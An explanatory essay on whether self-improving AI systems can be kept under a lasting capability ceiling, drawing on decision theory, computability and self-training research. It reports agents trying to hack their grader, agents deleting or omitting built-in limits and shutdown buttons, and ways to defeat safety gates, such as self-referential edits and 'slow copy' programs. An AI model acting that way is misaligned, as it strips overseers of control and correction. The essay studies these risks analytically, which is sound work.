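# Can a self-improving AI system be given a stable ceiling on its capability?

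## What a self-improving system is, and what a ceiling on it would be

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*) and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, according to an excerpt from a later book on Bookmate.

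Good did not say at what level of capability the intelligence explosion would end. Whether people could set such a level and maintain it depends on how systems improve themselves in practice. Today's systems change the software around a model, the model's weights, or the model that will succeed it, rather than redesigning themselves completely.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. In the first stage, the target is the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents and code, which the model learns to predict from the fragments before it. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

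Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Salvaggio describes the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely.

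Compute is the amount of computation a system uses, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If a better training method reaches the same results with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a developer can do as much with the same chips as it previously could with twice as many.

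### Three loops in use today

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms were used inconsistently. They define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which is anything that turns a piece of work into a quality signal, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a human rater. The evaluator determines what counts as better, so a self-improvement loop with a poor evaluator can run for a long time without improving anything people care about.

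The lightest self-improvement loop changes the scaffold, which many papers call a harness, and leaves the model's weights alone. The scaffold is everything that turns a model into an agent: its instructions, tools and memory, the program that runs its commands and returns the results, and the rule for when to stop. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example, and notes that a frozen model cannot inspect files, run a command or keep track of a long task without a scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary text and code, so a model that can program can rewrite it. The agent's own model proposes the edits or, if that model is too small or specialised, a separate coding model does.

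The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that all run on frozen models. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, the parent edits its own code to produce a child, and a benchmark scores the child, which may later become a parent. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that may rewrite itself only after proving that the change will help. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the newer system replaces this proof with benchmark results, so each change is supported by evidence from a sample of tasks but is not guaranteed to help.

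People can stop this loop from outside the code that the agent edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot edit the procedure that picks parents and keeps the archive, and whoever runs it can halt the search or discard a child. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) similarly keeps part of the system fixed while it evolves a harness for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness changes between iterations, but the same interface calls the model, executes its commands and records the whole run. By contrast, *SIA* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents in which the rules for making edits can also be edited.

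Self-training changes a model's weights. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a small programming task, and a computer runs the task's code, rejects the task if it is faulty and records the correct answer. The solver then attempts the task, and training updates the model's weights with one reward for setting useful tasks and another for solving them. The updated model starts the next round. The tasks are of three types, which *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists: deduction (predict what a program will output), abduction (find an input that gives a certain output) and induction (write a program that fits some examples). No human writes the questions or answers, but the check on each answer is still independent of the model because it relies on running the code.

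Other versions lack that independence. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. This improved benchmark results, but a majority can be wrong, and an evaluator of this kind shares the blind spots of the model it grades. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, applied the loop to pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Their model trained only on data generated by a search over possible computer programs, and its error on natural data still fell predictably as compute rose. They present the work as an initial proof of concept. In each of these cases, the developer controls the chips and can end the run or keep the result from being used.

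The widest loop runs through a whole laboratory. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next model. Staff train that model, which then helps develop its own successor. As Chen, Wang and Qu observe, the gains build up across a series of systems. No program edits itself, and Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Judgment is also spread out: test suites check code, experiments check ideas, benchmarks check the finished model, and people still largely choose which problems to pursue. Managers can stop the work, as can a government with the legal power to do so.

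People disagree about how far this loop has closed. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that models can carry out research projects. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's figure of three days of agent work for every day of a human researcher's work. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which models design and build their successors with little human input. "We are not there yet", the company wrote in a June 2026 post, which Scientific American covered in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One of those critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, thinks the growing share of AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful but not a great leap.

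### Ceiling, speed limit, gate and plateau

A ceiling is a level of capability that a system and its successors must not exceed, however long they keep improving. Let c(t) be the capability, at time t, of the best system among the original, all its edited versions and all its successors. A ceiling at level L requires c(t) ≤ L at every future time. Using a single number is a simplification, since real systems are strong in some domains and weak in others. For example, a law would set a ceiling if it permanently banned anyone from building a system better at AI research than the best human researchers, whatever the safeguards. The definition has to include successors because otherwise a laboratory could leave every existing model under the limit and train a new one above it.

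A speed limit restricts how fast capability may rise but sets no final level. In symbols, c(t + s) − c(t) ≤ r × s over any period s, where r is the permitted rate. If a system starts at 50 on some scale and may gain 10 points a year, it may reach 100 after five years and 200 after fifteen. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones. This wait is a first step towards a speed limit. A wait of d days per generation delays the nth generation by about n × d days but doesn't rule out any generation.

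A speed limit slows the growth of a system's capability without limiting how far it can eventually go. People often mistake it for a ceiling, partly because both set a level that the system may not pass in any given year. The wording of proposals adds to the confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which sounds like ruling out an outcome for good. A speed limit could prevent an explosion in Good's sense, where each gain brings on the next faster than people can respond, but capability could still reach the same level later. Amodei had said explicitly in the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

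The argument for a speed limit therefore depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car. The main question is whether safety research at the slower pace would show where the danger begins before anyone reaches that point.

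A gate is a limit that developers may pass once they meet a stated safety condition. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 is an example. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of capability thresholds, each requiring proof of safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time", in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A gate works as a ceiling if nobody can ever meet its condition, and is a formality if everybody can. Its strength depends much more on the condition, and on who decides whether a developer has met it, than on the capability level at which it is set.

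A plateau is a level at which improvement stops without anyone stopping it. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, reports a possible case on a public coding benchmark, where the gain from each extra round of revision shrinks toward zero. The evidence is ambiguous because the tasks left unsolved in later rounds are also fewer and harder. Bobadilla-Suarez argues that an agent with a frozen model must level off eventually, but that rewriting the scaffold can increase what the agent can do before then. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. Even the eventual limit is open to question, because freezing a model does not fix an agent's resources if its environment keeps supplying new information, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* notes.

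A plateau is a poor substitute for a ceiling, even at the level a regulator would have chosen, because nobody enforces it. *SIA* shows how one improvement loop can take over when another stalls. The system edits its scaffold until the edits stop helping, then begins to update the model's weights.

### Four tests of stability

A ceiling is stable only if it passes all four of these tests for as long as the system keeps improving, because a limit that holds at first may fail a year later.

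1. Does the limit survive the system's own changes? Chen, Wang and Qu include stopping rules among the parts of a harness, and an agent that may edit its harness may be able to edit those as well. They reserve the term "open-ended" for loops that change the criteria of improvement along with the system, leaving no fixed outside standard. The danger extends to evaluators that the system has no permission to touch. In the incident of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them, by Amodei's account.

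2. Does it survive cheaper routes to the same capability? Most practical limits restrict something that goes into capability, such as compute, because inputs are easier to count than abilities. Developers can then substitute another input. With compute fixed and algorithmic efficiency doubling every year (an invented rate, for illustration), a laboratory would have the equivalent of eight times its original compute after three years. Substitution also happens after training. Chen, Wang and Qu cite work by Snell and colleagues in which extra compute spent on search and revision, while a model was answering, could achieve more than the same compute spent on a larger model.

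3. Does it survive gains arriving from permitted domains? A domain-specific ceiling covers one kind of ability, such as designing pathogens, and leaves others free to rise. It fails if training in the permitted domains also raises the forbidden ability, an effect known as transfer. The experiment by Cowsik and colleagues is a striking instance of transfer in general, since their model became better at predicting natural data without having trained on any. It does not settle how much transfer to expect between two particular skills.

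4. Does it survive the incentives of those who must keep it? A ceiling needs keepers: a company, a regulator, a group of governments. Each may gain by breaking it, or may fear that a rival already has. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports. A permanent limit would ask for much more than six weeks. It would also need rival companies and several governments to accept the same terms at the same time, and Scientific American points out that no treaty obliges them to.

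### Why the question became practical in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and he also cited the Hugging Face incident. Altman soon agreed that the industry had to slow down, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. On 30 November both chief executives went further. Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Neither asked for a ceiling, and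 OpenAI, which considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, did not say at what level even the first of its limits would be set. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

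## Whether a limit built into a system survives its own changes

A developer could build a ceiling into the system as a rule in its code, as part of its goals, or as a check that every edit has to pass. Chen and colleagues describe work arguing that inputs that influence an agent can reach any control inside its running program, so the control has to be somewhere the agent cannot write to. An internal limit could still last if the system had no reason to remove it, or if a reliable check rejected every edit that would remove it.

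### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function scores how well the machine does, typically as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

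The searcher produces pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. Once it finds a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher. If the machine leaves the program alone, it can keep searching for something better, so the proof also has to show that rewriting now beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

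Whether a ceiling survives in such a machine depends on where the developer puts it. Suppose a line of the initial code stops the machine from using more than a certain amount of memory, while the utility function rewards only solved problems. If the searcher proves that deleting the line would raise expected reward, the machine deletes it. Now suppose the utility function gives a huge penalty to any future in which the machine or a successor exceeds level L. Deleting a safeguard that keeps the machine below L would then lower expected utility, and if the axioms are true and consistent, the searcher will never find a proof for deleting it. But someone must first write "capability above L" as a formula about hardware and environment, and nobody has such a formula for a system that works in the open world.

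The machine also has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited resources, it also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with benchmark results, which are a weaker guide to whether a change is useful. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues identify a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark performance and its potential for further self-improvement. A version that scores safely below a ceiling could therefore have the most capable descendants.

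### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proof faces another problem when it builds a successor that does its own reasoning. The question is how the original system can trust that later ones will keep goals similar to its own (LessWrong, *tiling agents*). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in their work on tiling agents, which build similar or slightly better versions of themselves that do the same in turn.

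The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem. A formal system T that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T can also prove. T therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, unless it is inconsistent and proves everything.

Now take an agent A that has to keep itself and its successors under a ceiling.

1. A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it keeps capability under the ceiling.
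2. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. A cannot list B's future actions, since the point of building B is that B will think of things that A has not. A knows only that B will take an action if T proves that action safe.
4. To approve B, A therefore has to prove in T that every action that T proves safe really is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the ones that are not.
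6. So A cannot approve B on the general ground that B reasons correctly, even though A and B reason in exactly the same way.

Stronger axioms let agents approve successors for a limited number of generations. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. If a developer stacks three such assumptions, the first agent can approve a second with two, the second can approve a third with one, and the third can approve a fourth with none. The fourth cannot approve another agent that also uses T. A ceiling has to hold for an unlimited line of successors, so no finite number of these assumptions is enough.

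The obstacle prevents a proof that the successor is trustworthy. The successor may still keep the limit, and an agent that accepts strong evidence instead of proof is not blocked. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probabilistic reflection, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, gets partly around the problem. The design in that paper requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. A ceiling has no end date, so someone would have to renew this trust repeatedly, and small chances of error would add up.

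Another option is to keep one layer of the system fixed. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would be more excited about work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. A fixed layer never has to approve its own replacement, so it doesn't need to trust a copy of itself, but someone still has to make sure it stays fixed.

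### When an agent would keep or remove its limit

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) asked when a rational agent that can change its own policy and utility function would preserve its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work takes the evaluation of outcomes as given, so it concerns what an agent would choose rather than what it could compute.

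Whether a built-in limit survives an agent's changes to itself depends on how the agent scores future outcomes. Suppose its utility function gives 10 points for finishing a project under the ceiling and 0 for any outcome above it. The agent could rewrite this function to give 100 points for finishing the project above the ceiling.

- If the agent scores the future with the new function, the rewrite is worth 100 points, and the agent removes its limit.
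- If it scores the future with its current function and predicts that the rewritten agent would go over the ceiling, the rewrite is worth 0, and the agent keeps the limit.
- If it uses its current function but does not predict that the rewrite will change its later behaviour, the rewrite seems to cost nothing. The agent might then remove the limit for a trivial reason.

Everitt and co-authors concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent has a reason to protect a ceiling that is part of its goals. The result is less reassuring about language models, which contain no utility function that a developer can read or edit. Training gives them tendencies, which more training can weaken without any decision by the model.

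An agent that protects its goals also protects a badly written limit from the people who want to correct it. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong addressed this problem by describing a corrigible agent, which does not resist its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and required that it pass the shutdown behaviour on to anything it builds.

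One proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utility function so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to block the button or to keep it working. If building a successor with a button takes 101 units of resources and building one without takes 100, an indifferent agent builds the one without. An agent that merely tolerates a capability ceiling would likewise have a reason to leave it out of a successor if copying it took any extra resources.

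*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent design that meets six corrigibility requirements. The result holds under stated conditions on the agent's environment and requires some physical design measures. The paper leaves open how to reason formally about approximate equivalence between agents when an agent may lose its utility function. Decision theory therefore does not rule out an agent that keeps its limits, but even this result relies partly on protection from outside the agent's reasoning.

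### Agents content with "good enough"

A developer might instead give the system a modest goal and expect it to stop improving once it has done enough. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result above a threshold, while a maximiser always seeks the best result. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. The agent meets this goal once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

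Armstrong argues that an agent that aims only to reach a set threshold on some goal can easily do so by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser for the same goal always does at least as well in expectation, and for a self-improving system, rewriting itself might be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

A commenter on the post illustrated this with a game show. A coin toss decides whether the contestant gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a second round, where the host offers 9 paperclips and, if the contestant refuses, offers 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts the first offer, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximiser would refuse the first offer, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

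Other commenters replied that the threshold should be part of the utility function. If paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility, both strategies give 8.5 and the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong responded that this agent is already a maximiser of a bounded quantity, and might obsessively count its paperclips to be more certain of having nine. A bounded goal also gives the agent no reason to avoid building a helper that keeps making paperclips after the ninth. One commenter suggested a utility function that rewards the agent only while the expected total stays between 8 and 11, which gives it a reason not to overshoot.

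That last version answers Armstrong's argument about paperclips, but it sets no ceiling on capability. An agent could use better sensors, more computing power and stronger defences against interference to be surer of making exactly nine paperclips. To work as a ceiling, the goal would have to penalise capability itself, in the agent and in everything it builds. This brings back the problem of writing that penalty down.

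### Bounded capacity and the two gates

A developer could also leave the system's goals alone and restrict the kinds of model it may become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out what restriction a system needs to keep learning reliably while it modifies itself.

Their measure of capacity is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). For a family of predictors that sort things into two classes, it is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules that split a line at one point, with either side positive, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three successive points plus, minus, plus, so the family's VC dimension is 2. If the rules instead label points by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d, which can change sign up to d times, the VC dimension is d + 1.

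Wang and colleagues call a family of predictors learnable if some fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to very probably come close to the best predictor in the family, whatever process generates the data. They consider every predictor that the system could reach through its own rule for accepting edits, and prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. If the dimension is finite, a standard bound gives the number of examples needed. If it is infinite, there are sets of examples of every size that the collection can fit however they are labelled, so a good fit to the examples doesn't show that a predictor will do well on new cases.

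The condition applies to the whole collection because limiting each step separately is not enough. A family with a single predictor has VC dimension 0, but a system that moves through infinitely many such families can end up able to fit anything.

To stay on the safe side of this boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that every edit pass two gates. The capacity gate requires the new family to lie inside a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires the error on a separate set of n examples to fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the real improvement that the developer wants from each edit, and ε allows for luck in the choice of examples:

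ε = c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small. The paper leaves the constant c unspecified, so the following example assumes c = 1.

Let K = 20, n = 57,500 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3, and ε = √(23 / 57,500) = 0.02. With τ = 0.01, measured error must fall by at least 0.05. Suppose the current predictor is a degree-5 polynomial with a measured error of 0.30.

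- A polynomial of degree 12 has a measured error of 0.24. Its VC dimension is 13 and the error has fallen by 0.06, so it passes both gates. The old predictor's true error was at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.26, so the improvement is real.
- The system next proposes degree 15, with an error of 0.21. The further fall of 0.03 is too small, and the validation gate rejects the edit even though it may be a real improvement.
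- Degree 40 gives an error of 0.10. The validation gate would accept it, but its VC dimension is 41 and the capacity gate rejects it.

Each accepted edit cuts measured error by at least 0.05, so a system that starts with an error of 0.30 can make at most six edits before improvement on this task stops. But Wang and colleagues let K, their cap on capacity, rise with the amount of training data, so a system that gathers more data can move to a larger model family and continue improving. The cap therefore sets no final limit on capacity.

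Even if K were permanently capped, we would know little about what the system can do in the world. VC dimension measures how many different patterns a family can fit, not how useful any member is. A single fixed program has VC dimension 0, even if it is the best AI researcher in existence. A huge table that can store any labels has an enormous VC dimension and no skill. Speed, tools and the number of copies at work don't affect VC dimension either.

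Such a cap would be loose for a language model. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings, and the VC dimension of a finite family is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. Every model that fits in that network, however capable, therefore belongs to a family with a VC dimension of at most 1.6 trillion. Better training could make the model much more capable while staying within the cap.

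The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, while a self-improving agent often chooses its own data. The gates work only if the system cannot rewrite them. Wang and colleagues say that the gates must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or subject to a further gate. The last option starts a regress, because each new gate needs the same protection, and they do not claim to have solved this.

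### What no checker can decide

A gatekeeper must also determine whether an edit breaks the ceiling, and no algorithm can do this for every possible edit. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, which includes never exceeding level L on any task.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after it next modifies itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result by constructing, for any program P, an agent that violates corrigibility exactly when P halts. An algorithm that could check all such agents correctly would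 solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Moser and colleagues show how an edit can defeat a particular gate. For a ceiling, the edit is a candidate program that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate itself. The program exceeds the ceiling if the gate approves it and stays below if the gate rejects it, so the gate either approves a breach or rejects a harmless edit. No gate that makes random choices can guarantee an error rate of at most a third, and hiding the gate's code only makes such a candidate harder to find. More powerful checkers are also limited, since according to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), even a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs cannot solve it for machines equipped with the same device.

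These theorems rule out a gate that makes no mistakes in either direction. A ceiling doesn't require such a gate, because wrongly rejecting a safe edit slows progress but does not break the limit. A gate that rejects every edit would preserve the ceiling, but a more useful one accepts an edit only if it comes with a proof, which a simple program can check, that the ceiling will hold. Moser and colleagues show that a proof-based gate for improvements misses infinitely many real ones, a limitation that applies to the Gödel machine. Gumbau Mezquita concludes more strongly that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have its safety certified to last. That holds for an algorithm that must judge every possible system, but a developer can accept only edits from a class that it knows how to check.

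A checker can always verify facts about a program's text, such as its size or whether an edit touched a protected file, though these facts may reveal little about what the program does. It can also check behaviour over a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues prove that with a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can run every candidate and determine its score within that limit without error. A candidate can't defeat this gate by running the whole gate inside itself, because it wouldn't finish in time.

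*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building systems that always halt, which makes their properties checkable in principle. In practice, a system can have too many states to check. The paper treats about 2⁸⁰ steps as the most that is tractable, but a machine with one megabit of memory has about 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a check covers one finite system at a time, but a self-modifying system may become any of infinitely many systems.

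Safety checks with a time limit are also easy to evade. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a "slow copy", a program that wastes a set number of steps and then does exactly what a dangerous program does. Any check that stops within those steps misses the dangerous behavior.

Moser and colleagues give an example in which nobody is trying to cheat. A program can solve all ten tasks on a test, but takes slightly longer than the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks it can do has fallen from ten to five. They use this to show that a rising score can hide a loss of ability. For a ceiling, the initial score of 0 is more worrying, because a rule that allowed scores up to 4 would have admitted the program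 when it could do all ten tasks. Tests that outsiders run under a time limit have the same weakness.

Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget, which would reveal successes that take longer than the usual budget allows. It is not yet known how quickly the gap can grow when a system adapts to the schedule of these checks. Their theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, so they establish neither limits nor guarantees for a gate that consults a person.

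## Whether self-training levels off by itself

The built-in limits discussed so far need a rule or gate that survives the system's changes to itself. But if self-training always levelled off before reaching a dangerous level of capability, developers could let it run without building in a limit. In experiments, self-training does level off, sometimes within two or three rounds, but mostly when only the model grades its answers.

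### How a model gains from its own answers

Self-training generates answers, selects some of them, trains on the selection and repeats. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes several candidate answers.
2. A verifier gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training changes the weights so that right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely.
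4. The updated model takes the next question.

The model writes every answer itself, so any gain has to come from how the answers are selected. Suppose a model's answers are right 55% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the evaluator accepts 44 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 71% of the accepted answers are right. A model that learned to imitate them would also score about 71%. If the evaluator accepted 80% of the wrong answers too, the accepted set would still be 55% right, and training on it would not improve the model.

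Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the answers after selection minus their accuracy before, which is 16 points in the example. When a model grades its own answers, the gap is positive if the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A round of training then raises the model's accuracy by at least the gap, minus any accuracy lost because the model imitates the selected answers imperfectly.

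Models cannot always tell right answers from wrong ones. Song and colleagues gave models 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% correctly. Having a model select among its own answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size they tested. This fits their explanation that a model which never learned a fact has little basis for checking the answer. They also tested 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a full grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-weight model got 8.8% of its attempts right, and selecting among them added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing because they could not check a grid reliably.

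### A model that learns from its own majority

A developer without an answer key can sample many answers to each question from the model and treat the most frequent one as correct. A model might get 55 of 100 questions right on average, while its most frequent answer is right on 70. For example, it could answer correctly 70% of the time on those 70 questions, which adds up to 49, and 20% of the time on the other 30, which adds 6. On those 30 questions, at least one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

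Now train the model on its majority answers, and suppose that each round moves it halfway towards always giving them.

| Round | Right on the 70 questions | Right on the other 30 | Average score | Questions solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 55.0 | 97 |
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 62.5 | 90 |
| 2 | 92.5% | 5% | 66.3 | 82 |
| 3 | 96.3% | 2.5% | 68.1 | 77 |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0 | 70 |

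Each gain is half the previous one, and the score approaches 70 without passing it. On the remaining 30 questions, training reinforces the model's mistakes. At first, the model could find the right answer to most of them within ten attempts, but it gradually loses that ability while its average score rises. With an answer key, the developer could keep the rare right answers to those 30 questions, and training would push the score towards 100.

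The limit of 70 assumes that the questions stay the same and that practice on one question never changes the majority answer to another. New questions can break both assumptions. *Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote questions and answers, majority voting filtered out the bad ones, and the model kept getting better as it trained on the rest. One of the tasks was multiplication, which suits this method because, unlike most subjects, it gets harder in small, even steps. A model that reliably multiplies three-digit numbers may still give the right answer for four-digit numbers more often than any particular wrong one. Training on the majority answers would make it reliable at four digits and able to learn five the same way.

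### How soon self-graded training runs out

Song and colleagues had four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, repeatedly answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers and train on the ones they accepted. The gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all the answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. Part of the first round's improvement came only from formatting, as the models learned to put the answer where the scoring program could read it. When the models judged answers more crudely, by labelling them without reasoning first, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

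They also found the side effect shown in the table above. Over successive rounds, a model became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many. They suggest this happened because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely produced.

These were 2024 models without post-training, and the experiment allowed them only short answers, so today's models might take more rounds to level off. Song and colleagues measured the share of a model's shortfall that selection could remove. With the better judging methods, this share grew steadily with the compute used in pretraining. Using a stronger model as the judge also increased it. The level at which self-graded training stops therefore depends on how good the model was at the start, and nobody can rely on it staying the same in the next generation.

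The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a finding by Huang and co-authors that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that researchers have demonstrated more improvement with higher-ranked evaluators.

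### Model collapse

Self-training can also make a model worse. In model collapse, each model trains on the output of the one before it, and quality and variety decline over the generations, with rare material disappearing first.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, isolates one cause with a very simple model that only stores how often each possible answer occurs. To make a successor, the system draws N answers at random and copies their frequencies. Let diversity, V, be the chance that two random answers differ. On average, each generation keeps a fixed fraction of it:

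V(next) = (1 − 1/N) × V(now)

If each generation of the model is trained only on 100 samples from the previous one, chance alone removes half the diversity after 69 generations and eventually leaves only one answer. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among the 100 samples, and once it drops out it cannot return.

Keeping the original data prevents the decline. Suppose the developer starts with 100 real answers, adds 100 generated ones in every generation, and trains each successor on the whole pool. Each new batch then makes up a smaller share of the data. In the same simple model, generation t removes a fraction 1/(N × (t + 1)²) of the diversity, and these losses add up to less than 1% however long the process runs. Zenil reviews the experimental literature and likewise concludes that replacing old data with generated data can cause collapse, while keeping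 or accumulating the old data can prevent it.

Collapse therefore results from a particular way of handling data, and developers can avoid it, though doing so only keeps a model from getting worse.

### Zenil's impossibility claim

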